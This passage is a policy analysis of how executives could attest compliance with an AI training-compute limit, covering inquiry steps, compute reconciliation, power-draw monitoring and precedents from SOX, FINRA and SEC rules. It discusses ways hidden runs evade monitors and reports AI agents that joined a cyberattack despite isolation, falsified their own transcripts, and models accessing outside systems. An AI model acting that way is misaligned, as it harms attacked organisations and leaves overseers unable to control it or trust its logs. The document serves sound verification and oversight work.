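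The signer can also ask what individual jobs were for. This is manageable because the company's 10,000 chips could complete at most 77 jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP in a 90-day quarter, even if they ran nothing else. A unit might split a run into smaller jobs, so the signer should also ask whether any job continued an earlier one.

**Warning signs.** A signer who receives a doubtful answer should also check it with someone other than the person who gave it. In the Business Guides case, the clerk learned the truth by calling the listed businesses, while the company was still defending its list. In the running example, an engineer from another unit could ask to see the results of the supposed hardware test. If the signer still has doubts after the follow-up, the signer should disclose the matter as an exception in the attestation.

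**Private interviews.** The chance of interviewing someone who knows about a prohibited run depends heavily on the pool from which interviewees are chosen. Suppose the company has 3,000 employees, 20 of whom know about the run. If interviewers choose 30 employees at random, they have about an 18 per cent chance of meeting anyone who knows. If all 20 are among the 300 people able to start or supervise large jobs, and the interviewers choose 30 at random from that group, the chance rises to 89 per cent.

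An interviewee who knows about the run may not disclose it. If each person who knew had a one-in-four chance of speaking up, the interviews would expose the run about 40 per cent of the time. Employees may also be less candid with their employer than with a verifier, who has no say over their careers. Still, the interviews take little time, since 30 of them at half an hour each add up to 15 hours a quarter.

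**Refusals and non-answers.** A blank reply should never count as a "no". The record should include anyone who refused, answered a different question or was away. They may have innocent reasons, such as illness or a lawyer's advice. But a summary reading "no breaches reported" would hide these cases from the signer, who should therefore see the names and the original replies.

If a unit head answers ten days before the quarter ends, the company's chips could still complete eight more runs above the limit in that time. Asking the important questions again after the quarter ends covers those ten days and lets people correct earlier answers before the chief executive relies on them.

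The signer can delegate most of this work, and in a company of this size must do so. The water rules even allow an officer to authorise someone else to sign reports, if the authorisation is in writing, goes to the regulator and names a person or post with overall responsibility for the facility or for the company's environmental matters. An AI agreement should be stricter about who signs, because the signature is meant to make the most senior person ask questions. The chief executive should personally question the heads of computing, model training and security, and decide whether to accept the explanation for each warning sign.

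### Does a list become the most anyone does?

The main objection to prescribed steps is that signers will complete them and inquire no further. Anyone hiding a breach can also prepare for the steps. The two unit heads would know to expect a question about model parameters and could agree on their answers in advance.

Section 889 gives the objection some support. The Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026) proposes applying one standard of reasonable inquiry to all the security bans in government contracts. According to its explanation, this would reduce contractors' liability risk by making clear that they need not conduct an audit or gather information outside their possession.

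However, the proposal would also extend the duty to inquire. Contractors must currently inquire before stating that they do not use the banned equipment, but not before stating that they will not supply it to the government. Under the proposal, both statements would require an inquiry (Cassidy, Fein and colleagues, 2026, *Proposed FAR Part 40 Rule*). Even a limited standard is an improvement for a contractor who previously had no duty to ask.

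A list also makes failures easier to prove. If it raised the verifier's chance of catching a missing inquiry from one in five to four in five, the minimum penalty in the earlier example would fall from 30 to 7.5. A lighter penalty should make honest people less reluctant to sign.

The best answer to the objection is to combine a minimum list of steps with a general duty to pursue warning signs. The signer must complete every step, but completing them is no defence if the signer ignores an odd result. To limit judgement by hindsight, the agreement should define "warning sign" and adopt the protection in Rule 11. The verifier could also add a few new questions each quarter so that nobody could prepare all the answers in advance.

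This would not stop every signer from doing the minimum. A chief executive who wants to find nothing can still ask questions half-heartedly and accept weak explanations. But the explanations would be on record, and a tribunal could judge whether a reasonable person would have accepted them.

### Whether the wording makes people more honest

The steps depend on people answering truthfully, so it would help if a solemn promise made them more honest. The largest test, *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld and colleagues, 2024), had 21,506 people in Britain and the United States play a game in which they could make more money by evading a tax. Some first took one of 21 honesty oaths, while others took none.

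Ten of the oaths improved tax compliance by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the most successful nearly halved evasion. The other eleven had no statistically clear effect. Neither experts nor laypeople predicted which oaths would work best, so the agreement's drafters should test several wordings instead of trusting their instincts.

Adding an oath to the questions that unit heads answer takes little effort and seems worthwhile. But the participants were playing alone for small sums. An oath could have much less effect on two managers who have already concealed a training run, because they have their careers to protect and each other to consider.

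There is no good evidence that moving the signature to the top of a form makes people more honest. *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports in comparison to signing at the end* (Shu and colleagues, 2012) reported that it did, but in 2020 the same researchers and two colleagues reported that they could not reproduce the effect. In 2021, the research blog Data Colada published strong evidence that someone had fabricated the data in the paper's experiment on car insurance customers, and the journal retracted the paper. In any case, a signature at the top of an attestation would come before the account of the inquiry it is supposed to confirm.

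### A draft clause on inquiry

This wording is original and would follow the definition of knowledge:

> Before signing, the signer must (a) ask the holder of every post listed in the annex the questions set out there, questioning the heads of computing, model training and security in person; (b) send someone from outside the unit concerned to investigate every warning sign, and personally decide whether the explanation is adequate; (c) arrange private interviews with at least 30 people, chosen at random from those able to start or supervise large jobs; (d) read a list of every refusal and missing answer; and (e) repeat the in-person questions after the quarter ends and no more than two days before signing. A warning sign is a missing or inconsistent answer, or a large use of computing that its stated purpose does not explain. Completing these steps does not excuse ignoring a warning sign.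 A tribunal must consider what it was reasonable to believe at the time. The signer may delegate work under this article unless it requires personal action, but remains responsible for all of it.

In the running example, both guilty unit heads answer that no job in their units changed a model's parameters. But the ledger lists a hardware test that occupied all 10,000 chips for 28 hours, far longer than the company's other tests. The chief executive sends an engineer from another unit to look at the results, and the engineer finds none. If the unit heads had forged convincing results and nobody in the interviews had spoken up, the chief executive could have signed truthfully. Inspectors who later discovered the run would have a false written answer from each unit head.

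## Records the signer must review

A chief executive who relies on briefings sees only what subordinates choose to include. Neither guilty unit head would mention the training run, and a colleague summarising the quarter in good faith would probably leave out a hardware test because it seemed routine. The agreement should therefore name the records the signer must read, so that subordinates do not make that choice.

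People also prepare records, so the choice of records matters. A good record comes from someone other than the people whose work it describes, covers all activity, and is hard to alter afterwards.

Few records meet all three tests. The electricity bill comes from an outside supplier, covers every chip on the site and is hard to forge, but it contains little more than a monthly total. The compute ledger is much more detailed, but each unit writes the descriptions of its own jobs. The signer therefore has to compare several records.

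| Record | Breach it could reveal | How someone could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventory | Training on undeclared chips | Keep chips at a partner's site, or buy types that the agreement does not track |
| Compute ledger | A large job with no permitted purpose | Describe the job falsely, split it up or keep it out of the ledger |
| Power records and cloud bills | Computing that is missing from the ledger | Run the hidden job in place of declared work, or rent chips through another company |
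| Register of models and training runs | An unexplained new model, or small runs that together exceed the limit | Leave the model out, or register it as an older one |
| Incident reports | Blocked jobs, security alerts and unexplained chip use | Class the event as minor, or never write it up |
| Internal whistleblowing file | Suspicions that never reached the signer | Discourage complaints, or close them after a token check |
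| Logs of AI agents | Runs that software started without anyone asking | Log only some activity, or let agents alter their own logs |

### Chips the ledger may leave out

Baker and colleagues separate two tasks for a verifier: accounting for the use of known data centres, and making sure there are no hidden ones. A ledger helps only with the first, so the signer also needs an inventory of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares a chip registry to the accounting system for nuclear material. Each chip would have a unique identifier, and the registry would track it from the factory to its destruction. The paper rates such registries as feasible in the near term. For the signer, the manufacturer's delivery records are better evidence than a count by the company's own data-centre staff.

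An inventory can still miss chips that the agreement does not cover. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an agreement must specify which chip types to track, and its analysis leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors. The signer should therefore review all large purchases of computing hardware, including types the agreement does not track.

Rented chips will not appear in the inventory. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud providers calculate how much computing each customer uses by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the seconds they were active and their utilisation (the share of peak speed they achieved). Providers would report the totals twice a year to the American export-control authorities or accredited auditors. For an attestation, the provider could send the same figures straight to the signer's office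 rather than through the unit that rented the chips.

The proposal lets providers assume a standard utilisation if they have not measured it, which could hide a breach. If the provider assumes 40 per cent and the job ran at full speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would be recorded as 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The company should assume full speed unless someone has measured a lower utilisation. It should also give the signer a list of partners and subsidiaries that rent chips on its behalf, because their bills may never reach its accounts department.

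### Checking that the totals add up

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe compute accounting, in which the operator of a data centre records what its chips did and others verify as much of that record as they can. The operator then tries to show that the unverified chip time is too little for a violation.

In the running example, the company has 10,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 per cent utilisation over 90 days, they perform

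10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Suppose the hidden run takes 4 per cent of this, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, above the limit of 10²⁴. At full speed, it would occupy every chip for about 35 hours, slightly longer than the 28-hour test described earlier.

The ledger's total would still be correct because it includes the run, though under a false description. A job should therefore count as explained in the reconciliation only if a record from outside the responsible unit supports its stated purpose. For a hardware test, this could be results that another team received and used. Without such a record, the 4 per cent counts as unexplained.

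The company might then apply a tolerance of 5 per cent, a common rule of thumb for what matters in a financial audit. But 5 per cent of its computing is about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well over what a prohibited run would need. The signer could see the unexplained 4 per cent, note that it was within tolerance and sign.

The tolerance should instead come from the limit. If L is the limit, C is the company's computing per quarter and n is the number of quarters over which someone might spread a run, the unexplained share must stay below

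L ÷ (n × C)

For a single quarter, the tolerance is 10²⁴ ÷ (3.1 × 10²⁵), or 3.2 per cent. But engineers can pause a training run and resume it later. A run that used 2.5 per cent of the company's computing in each of two quarters would exceed the limit while staying under 3.2 per cent in both. Allowing for a run spread over four quarters reduces the tolerance to 0.8 per cent.

| Chips | Computing per quarter | Maximum unexplained share, one quarter | Maximum unexplained share, run spread over four quarters |
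|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 32% | 8% |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 0.32% | 0.08% |

No single percentage suits all these companies. An absolute cap is simpler, requiring unexplained computing over any four consecutive quarters to total less than one run at the limit.

The company must also count the operations its chips actually performed. Scher and Thiergart explain that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run reported as 10²⁵ FLOP might have used 1.5 × 10²⁵. That difference of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP is five times the limit.

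Unused capacity is harder to deal with. At 40 per cent utilisation, the company's chips could have performed another 4.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP during the quarter, enough for 46 prohibited runs. Some of that capacity comes from chips sitting idle, and some from chips running declared jobs at less than full capacity. Someone with enough control over the machines could use it for a training run and keep that run out of the ledger.

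Scher and Thiergart suggest a partial solution: restricting the data links between small groups of chips. The groups could still answer users' text queries but could not efficiently train a model together. One of their examples is a group of 128 chips, which would perform just under 10²⁴ FLOP in a quarter at full speed. The company could leave such groups out of a single quarter's reconciliation. However, the restrictions might prevent work with images and video, and they could become ineffective if methods of training across slow connections improve.

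### What power measurements can add

Total power use is a poor guide to how much computing took place, which limits its value as a check on the ledger even when the meter is outside the company's control. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain that the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and other things that the operator controls. An operator can do the declared work with less energy and use the energy saved for hidden work.

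The three researchers took measurements on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. A verifier who also knew the number format of the declared work still could not rule out hidden computing equal to at least 41 per cent of the chip's peak capacity. The theoretical upper bound was 116 per cent, which exceeds 100 because hidden work may use a faster format. Under a series of favourable conditions, some of which no verifier can yet meet, the bound fell to 5.9 per cent. If that figure applied to the company's 10,000 chips, hidden work could total about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a quarter, enough for more than four runs at the limit.

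The pattern of power use may be more informative, because large training runs alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, which gives a data centre's power use a rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for this rhythm in simulated data. Their method detected at least 96 per cent of runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needed at least two power readings a second, so it would not work with a monthly bill.

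The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, the disguised training needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing for the same result. These findings still need testing in a real data centre, and other repetitive work can produce a similar rhythm. But if the rhythm appeared during a supposed hardware test, the signer would have good reason to ask for the test results.

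Sensors on individual chips can reveal more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) attached a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the chip while it was idle and while it answered prompts. Software then flagged anything that looked different from those recordings. The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second periods that contained prohibited training, including training that ran alongside declared work.

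This result depends on an honest reference recording. When Kimpson added 18 periods of training to the 340 periods used to set the alarm threshold, the system completely missed one of the disguised training runs and gave no sign that anything was wrong. The signer should therefore find out who made the reference recording. The experiment also treated all training as prohibited, so an agreement that allows small runs would need a way to tell them apart from large ones.

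For now, the signer will have to rely mainly on the company's own records. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after five years of serious effort.

### Models, incidents and complaints

A prohibited run produces a model, which someone will presumably want to store and use. For each new model, the register should list the earlier model it came from and the computing used in each step. Adding up the computing can reveal a series of small runs that together exceed the limit. The signer's staff should also compare the register with the models in storage and in use, because anyone who concealed a run would probably leave the resulting model out of the register.

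Incident reports may contain the first sign of a breach, such as an engineer's complaint that a hardware test had delayed other work. The signer should read every report about training or unexplained chip use, including those that staff closed as minor. Staff may not report every incident, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that no breach occurred.

The internal whistleblowing file needs more care than the other records because employees may stop complaining if they know that the chief executive will read what they wrote, especially if the complaint is about the chief executive. Someone outside management, such as an independent director, could keep the file and remove identifying details before passing complaints on. If so few people could have known the facts that even an anonymous complaint might identify its author, the director could tell the signer only what to investigate,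 such as a particular hardware test. Complaints about the signer should go to the verifier.

### Activity that no employee knows about

The inquiry described so far relies on somebody knowing about a breach. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, make that less likely. An agent with access to the company's chips might be told to improve a model and respond by starting dozens of training jobs overnight. If nobody read the logs, all 60 unit heads could truthfully answer that they knew of no prohibited run.

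An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 shows how difficult such logs can be to use. It was a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, rather than a prohibited training run. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

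Agents had falsified passages in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated, although only on a small scale. The data also missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

Agents' own logs can therefore fail all three tests of a good record. The signer should give more weight to records that agents cannot write or edit, such as a separately controlled list of every job the chips ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes an independent record of the data entering and leaving a cluster, which could help show how the company used its chips. That record would not cover chips the company had failed to declare.

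The signer may also be unable to resolve a suspicion before the signing deadline. METR acknowledges that a full investigation of agent misbehaviour could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In that case, the signer should list the suspicion as a disclosed exception and attest to the rest.

Under the definition proposed earlier, the company knows only what the signer and the sub-certifiers know, and in this case they know nothing. A company could exploit that by assigning risky work to agents and leaving the logs unread. But if the company were responsible for knowing every line of its logs, it would have a reason to keep fewer logs.

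A size threshold would avoid most of this problem. At 40 per cent utilisation, the company could run at most about 3,100 jobs of 10²² FLOP or more in a quarter, which is few enough for its staff to list and check. The company should therefore be treated as knowing whatever its records show about jobs of that size, even if nobody has read them. It should also be required to keep those records, so that deleting them is no defence. Smaller jobs that train the same model should be added together when applying the threshold.

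The test for the signer would still be reasonable inquiry, which here includes reading a report on the large jobs that AI agents started and following up on anything odd. A tribunal would only need to decide what the records contained and who should have looked at them, not whether an AI agent can know anything.

### A technical co-signer

No chief executive can read all this raw material. Kimpson's monitor produced one false alarm per 8.8 hours of permitted work. If every one of the 10,000 chips had a monitor with that false-alarm rate, there would be about 2.5 million false alarms a quarter. Staff will have to filter the records, and the signer should receive the totals, a list of the largest jobs and every unexplained item.

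Even then, many chief executives would not know whether a hardware test could reasonably occupy 10,000 chips for 35 hours. A technical co-signer could help by certifying that the reconciliation is correct and that the list of unexplained items is complete. American company accounts already need a second such certification, from the chief financial officer.

The head of computing probably understands the records best, but is also responsible for the ledger. An outside engineer would be more independent but might see only what the company chose to provide. A better candidate is a senior engineer who manages no computing or training, can inspect the systems directly and reports to the board. A small company without such a person would have to hire an outsider and guarantee that person the same direct access to its systems.

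The chief executive might sign whatever the engineer has approved. To prevent this, the co-signer should give the chief executive a written list of the unexplained items, and the chief executive should remain responsible for following them up. The chief executive could not later claim ignorance of anything on the list. This would still fail if the co-signer were part of the deception.

Secrecy is less of an obstacle inside the company than outside it. Scher and Thiergart warn that the code and models in a full record of training runs could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. But the signer mostly needs to know the size, purpose and timing of each job, and can do without the code. If the company does secret government work that the signer has no clearance to examine, the attestation should disclose that gap and the number of chips involved, if the government allows it.

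Sharing the underlying records with a foreign verifier is riskier. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that existing technology can check private data without revealing them. He cites, for example, a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined. He thinks such methods are probably good enough for commercial models, but would not rely on them to protect state secrets from a determined effort by the United States or China.

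### A draft clause on records

The following wording is new and would supplement the clause on inquiry:

> Before signing, the signer must read (a) the chip inventory and a summary of all rented computing; (b) a reconciliation of the compute ledger with the available chips and any independent measurements; (c) the register of models and training runs; (d) every incident report and internal complaint about prohibited training, with details that identify complainants removed; and (e) a list of all jobs above 10²² FLOP that AI agents started. Computing counts as explained only if a record from outside the responsible unit supports its stated purpose. Over any four consecutive quarters, unexplained computing must total less than one training run at the limit; the signer must disclose any excess as an exception. A technical co-signer who manages no computing or training must certify the reconciliation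 and give the signer a written list of unexplained jobs. The company must keep records of every job above 10²² FLOP and is treated as knowing what they contain, even if no one has read them. Jobs that train the same model count as one.

In the running example, no outside record supports the hardware test, so its 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP exceed the tolerance. The chief executive must investigate the test and disclose the excess. If the two unit heads had trained the model on spare capacity and kept the job out of the ledger, the reconciliation might have shown no discrepancy. The signer would then have learned of the job only if a power measurement, a complaint or the model itself revealed it.

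## Certifying a process, an outcome or both

The agreement has to specify what the chief executive certifies after asking the questions and reading the records. The four options are that no breach occurred, that controls against breaches exist, that staff followed and tested those controls, and that the signer carried out the required inquiry.

Suppose the company in the running example has an ordinary control that requires compliance staff to approve any job above 10²² FLOP that changes a model's parameters. The unit submitting a job states whether the job will change parameters. The two guilty unit heads described their run as hardware testing, so it never reached compliance. At the end of the quarter, compliance staff tested the control by confirming that each of 50 approved jobs had an approval form, and the chief executive did not ask anyone any questions.

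| Statement | In the example | Could the chief executive find out? |
|---|---|---|
| No training run exceeded the limit | False | Only through an inquiry that exposed the run |
| The company had controls | True | Yes, by looking at them |
| Staff followed the controls | False | Only through an inquiry that exposed the run |
| Staff tested the controls | True | Yes, by reading the test results |
| I carried out the required inquiry | False | The chief executive already knows |

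The third candidate takes up two rows because following a control is different from testing it. A statement that staff followed the controls is formally a process statement, but it is as hard to vouch for as the outcome because it depends on what people in 60 units did. It is also nearly always false if read literally, since someone in a large company will have skipped a form.

The test in the example was genuine but could not have found the run, because it covered only approved jobs. Testing the largest jobs, whatever their label, would have worked better. At 40 per cent utilisation, the company's chips can complete at most 31 jobs of 10²⁴ FLOP or more in a quarter, so checking the real purpose of the 31 largest jobs in the ledger would catch any single job that broke the limit.

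The statement about the inquiry needs no knowledge qualifier because it describes only the signer's own conduct. A chief executive who signs it without having asked anyone is lying.

### How much a signature should reassure a verifier

A verifier mainly wants to know whether a prohibited run took place. Signers cannot guarantee what other people did, so their lawyers qualify any statement about it. Signers can describe the company's controls without a qualifier, but that description may be true even while a breach continues.

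A signed statement is weaker evidence of compliance when more companies in breach could get an honest executive to sign it. Suppose that 5 per cent of companies are hiding a breach and that every executive of a compliant company signs. If the statement is that controls exist, and 90 per cent of the companies in breach have controls on paper, the chance that a company with a signed statement is hiding a breach falls only from 5 to 4.5 per cent. If the statement is "I know of no breach", and one in five chief executives of companies in breach knows of it and won't lie, the chance falls to 4 per cent. If the agreement requires an inquiry that exposes 60 per cent of breaches before the executive signs that statement, the chance falls to 2.1 per cent.

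These percentages are invented, but they show that most of the value comes from what the signer did before signing. Deleting the qualifier helps only if fear of liability makes executives search harder, because the deletion itself gives the signer no new information.

### The certificate in American company reports

The best-known personal attestation covers both process and outcome. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required chief executives and chief financial officers to certify their companies' quarterly and annual reports. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, implemented the requirement that year in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002). The rule lets officers limit two statements to what they know: that the report contains nothing materially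 false or misleading, and that the financial information fairly presents the company's condition.

The statements about controls have no such qualifier. The officers certify that they are responsible for the company's disclosure controls, designed those controls to bring material information to their attention, and evaluated them within the 90 days before filing. They also certify that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about significant weaknesses and any fraud involving management or employees with a significant role in the controls.

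This combination makes it harder to benefit from ignorance, because an officer who certifies the accounts "based on my knowledge" also certifies having designed a system to supply that knowledge. But a well-designed system can still fail to give the officer a particular fact. The SEC also declined to prescribe a method for evaluating controls and expected each company to develop its own. In a similar certification about training runs, the test of 50 approved jobs might therefore count as an evaluation.

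An AI agreement should copy two other features of the rule. Officers may not sign through a power of attorney or change the certificate's wording, even trivially, so a company's lawyers cannot add a qualifier. The SEC can also act against a company that neglects its disclosure controls, even if its reports turn out to be accurate. The small penalty proposed earlier for signing without an inquiry follows the same principle.

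The certificate has had less legal force on its own than its wording suggests. In *SOX 302 Certifications* (2007), the lawyer Robert Zito reviewed the first five years of enforcement and found that the SEC brought false-certification claims only alongside allegations of fraud or serious accounting irregularities. In lawsuits by investors, two federal appeals courts refused to infer an intent to deceive from an inaccurate certificate alone. They required signs that should have made the signer suspicious, such as glaring irregularities in the accounts.

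Those investors had to show intent because they were suing for securities fraud. Criminal prosecutions for false certifications also require proof of what the signer knew. Under the definition of knowledge proposed earlier, a verifier seeking a civil penalty would have to show only that a reasonable inquiry would have revealed the breach.

### A certificate about processes alone

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American brokerage firms, asks for much less. Under its *3130. Annual Certification of Compliance and Supervisory Processes*, each firm's chief executive certifies every year that the firm has processes to establish, maintain, review, modify and test its compliance policies. The policies must be "reasonably designed" to achieve compliance with securities law and FINRA's rules.

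The certificate has no knowledge qualifier and hardly needs one, because little of it could turn out to be false. The chief executive certifies that the firm has processes for maintaining reasonably designed policies, but not that the policies worked or that anyone obeyed them. The firm must prepare a report on these processes before the chief executive signs, but the report "need not contain any conclusions" reached by carrying them out.

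The rule requires the chief executive to meet the chief compliance officer at least once a year to review the firm's compliance efforts and address significant problems. One person may hold both posts, in which case there is presumably no second person to consult. If the compliance officer concludes that there is not enough basis for the certificate, a chief executive who signs anyway violates FINRA's standards of conduct.

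That comes close to giving the compliance officer a veto, and an AI agreement could give the technical co-signer the same power. That power would be most useful against a chief executive inclined to accept weak explanations.

A separate FINRA rule requires firms to test and verify their supervisory procedures. But in the running example, a chief executive who had held the annual meeting could truthfully sign a certificate modelled on Rule 3130 while the prohibited run was under way.

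### How comments changed a certificate for loan-backed securities

A later SEC rule shows what happens when a regulator asks executives to vouch for a result and they object. Asset-backed securities pay investors from a pool of loans, such as mortgages. Companies that qualify can register once and then sell these securities in batches without waiting for SEC staff to review each one. Credit ratings used to determine who qualified, but many of those ratings proved badly wrong in the financial crisis. In *Asset-Backed Securities Disclosure and Registration*, the SEC (2014) replaced the ratings test with conditions that include a personal certificate for every sale.

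| Version | What the signer certifies about payments to investors |
|---|---|
| 2010 proposal | To the signer's knowledge, there is a reasonable basis to believe that the loans will produce enough cash |
| 2011 proposal | Based on the signer's knowledge, the arrangement is designed to produce enough cash, with no guarantee that it will |
| 2014 rule | Based on what the signer knows at the time, there is a reasonable basis to conclude that the arrangement is structured to produce the expected cash, with no guarantee that it will |

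Many of the companies and banks that commented on the first version feared that it would amount to a guarantee. Some commenters on the second version wanted executives to vouch only for the description in the prospectus, partly because chief executives have limited expertise in credit analysis. Members of one trade association who invest in these securities supported the aim, but worried that executives would fear lawsuits if the securities performed badly and that fewer securities would be issued.

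The SEC softened the wording but kept a statement about the cash. It added a paragraph preserving the signer's legal defences and accepted that signers may rely on other people's work. It became stricter about who may sign. The 2011 proposal would have let the executive in charge of securitisation sign, while the final rule requires the chief executive. According to Cadwalader's *At Long Last—SEC Adopts Final Regulation AB II*, a law firm's summary, signers must use the prescribed wording verbatim.

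The phrase "reasonable basis to conclude" would be useful in an AI agreement because an executive who has looked at nothing has no basis for a conclusion. A signer could certify that they have a reasonable basis to conclude that the company's controls would detect a training run above the limit. The disclaimer about guarantees would be less appropriate for the outcome statement, because that statement covers training in a quarter that has already ended, whereas borrowers may stop paying after the certificate is signed.

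Companies that sell asset-backed securities can also avoid the certificate by registering each sale separately or selling privately. An AI developer would have no alternative, so wording that honest executives refuse to sign would do more damage.

There is some evidence that investors find certificates worthwhile. The SEC reviewed studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley certificates and found that most showed a neutral or positive effect on share prices and other market measures, though it warned that the comparison with asset-backed securities was imperfect. Share prices also do not measure how much misconduct the certificates prevented.

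### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, six AI executives and President Trump signed a document about controls, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the name his administration now uses for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

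Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the promises. Each company will have internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment and to ensure that the models do not hack into other systems. An internal team will ensure that the controls are "operating as intended", an external auditor or evaluator will assess whether they are, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the work.

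The accord is voluntary and sets no penalty for breaking these promises. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up one of its terms as "police yourselves". The accord also has no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out.

The executives signed promises about the future. If each of them also signed an attestation a year later that the controls had operated as intended, this would show that the company had controls and that a named person would vouch for them. It would also give outsiders a reason to ask for particular documents, such as the external auditor's findings and the reports to the board committee.

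The attestation would not show what the company had intended the controls to do. In the running example, the ledger recorded the units' own descriptions, as it was designed to, so it operated as intended throughout the prohibited run. Without a common testing method, two companies could also sign the same sentence about controls of very different quality. The attestation also would not cover the size of training runs, which the accord does not limit.

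The promise about hacking is closer to an outcome statement. Mascellino notes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. A company that had such an incident could truthfully attest that it had controls, had found a failure and was fixing it, but not that no model had accessed an outside system in an unintended way. A verifier who received only the first attestation might never learn of the incident.

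### Controls that exist only on paper

In *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003), the legal scholar Kimberly Krawiec criticises American laws that reduce a company's liability if it can show it has an effective compliance system. She finds little evidence that these systems reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they do not. Courts and agencies can easily see that a company has a system but struggle to judge whether it works. Companies therefore have reason to build systems that look effective but do little to change how they behave.

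An AI agreement can avoid part of this problem by setting the same penalty for breaking the limit whether or not a company had good compliance controls. But the chief executive would still benefit from controls that satisfied the attestation and never found a violation.

Zito cites the hospital company Tenet Healthcare as an example of certificates failing. The SEC alleged that its executives had exploited a loophole in Medicare payments and concealed how much the company's growth depended on it, although they had signed certificates and internal statements. Tenet paid $10 million without admitting the allegations. The case is weak evidence against certification, because most of the growth came before the 2002 law, but it illustrates that controls run by senior executives offer little protection against those executives.

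One remedy is to make the signer report test results. People independent of the units could submit disguised training jobs, labelled as hardware tests or data processing, and count how many the compliance staff caught. They could stop each job once staff had had a chance to question it, so the tests would use little computing. If the controls miss a fraction m of disguised jobs, the chance that they catch all 30 in a series is

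(1 − m)³⁰

If the controls miss 10 per cent of disguised jobs, the chance of a perfect score is about 4 per cent. A perfect score would therefore be good evidence that the true miss rate is lower than that. In the running example, compliance staff relied on the units' own descriptions and would probably have caught none of the disguised jobs. The chief executive would have learned from that result that a ledger entry of "hardware testing" was very weak evidence of what a job was.

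An honest executive can report such results without a qualifier, even when they are bad, because they are recorded facts. If staff caught 27 of 30 disguised jobs, the executive can say so and disclose the three failures as exceptions. But two senior managers with inside knowledge may hide a real run better than the testers hide the test jobs. A company could also choose easy disguises, so the verifier should choose some of them.

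The other remedy is to combine an unqualified statement about the inquiry with an outcome statement based on that inquiry. New York's transaction-monitoring rule for banks has a similar structure. If a prohibited run later came to light, the verifier could start by examining what the chief executive did, which is easier to prove than what he or she believed. An executive who had completed the inquiry would have a good defence.

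This creates a problem for honest signers because the inquiry has many steps. If one unit head was ill and never answered, an unqualified statement that the signer completed every step would be false. The signer must therefore be able to list omissions as disclosed exceptions. A signer might abuse this by listing half the company, but the list would show the verifier where to investigate.

### A draft form of attestation

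The following form is new. It expands the two-part statement proposed with the definition of knowledge.

> The signer must make these statements in exactly these words: "(a) The company had every control listed in the annex throughout the quarter. (b) The controls were tested by people independent of the units, and I attach all the results, including every failure. (c) I completed every step of the inquiry that this agreement requires. (d) On the basis of that inquiry, I know of no training run above the limit this quarter. The attached list contains every exception to these statements." The tests must check the purpose of every job large enough to exceed the limit and include at least 30 disguised jobs, some chosen by the verifier. The signer must not sign if the technical co-signer objects in writing that the basis is inadequate. Having controls does not reduce the company's liability for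 a breach.

In the running example, the chief executive who asked nobody anything could truthfully sign (a), but not (c), nor (d) under the agreement's definition of knowledge. Under (b), the testers would have had to find out what the supposed hardware test was for, and the test of 50 approval forms would not have been enough. If the two unit heads had kept the run out of the ledger and lied convincingly, an executive who did everything required could have truthfully signed all four statements.

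## Evidence kept behind the signature

A chief executive who carried out the whole inquiry and one who skipped it could sign identical attestations. The evidence file records the signer's inquiry, so a verifier can tell the two executives apart.

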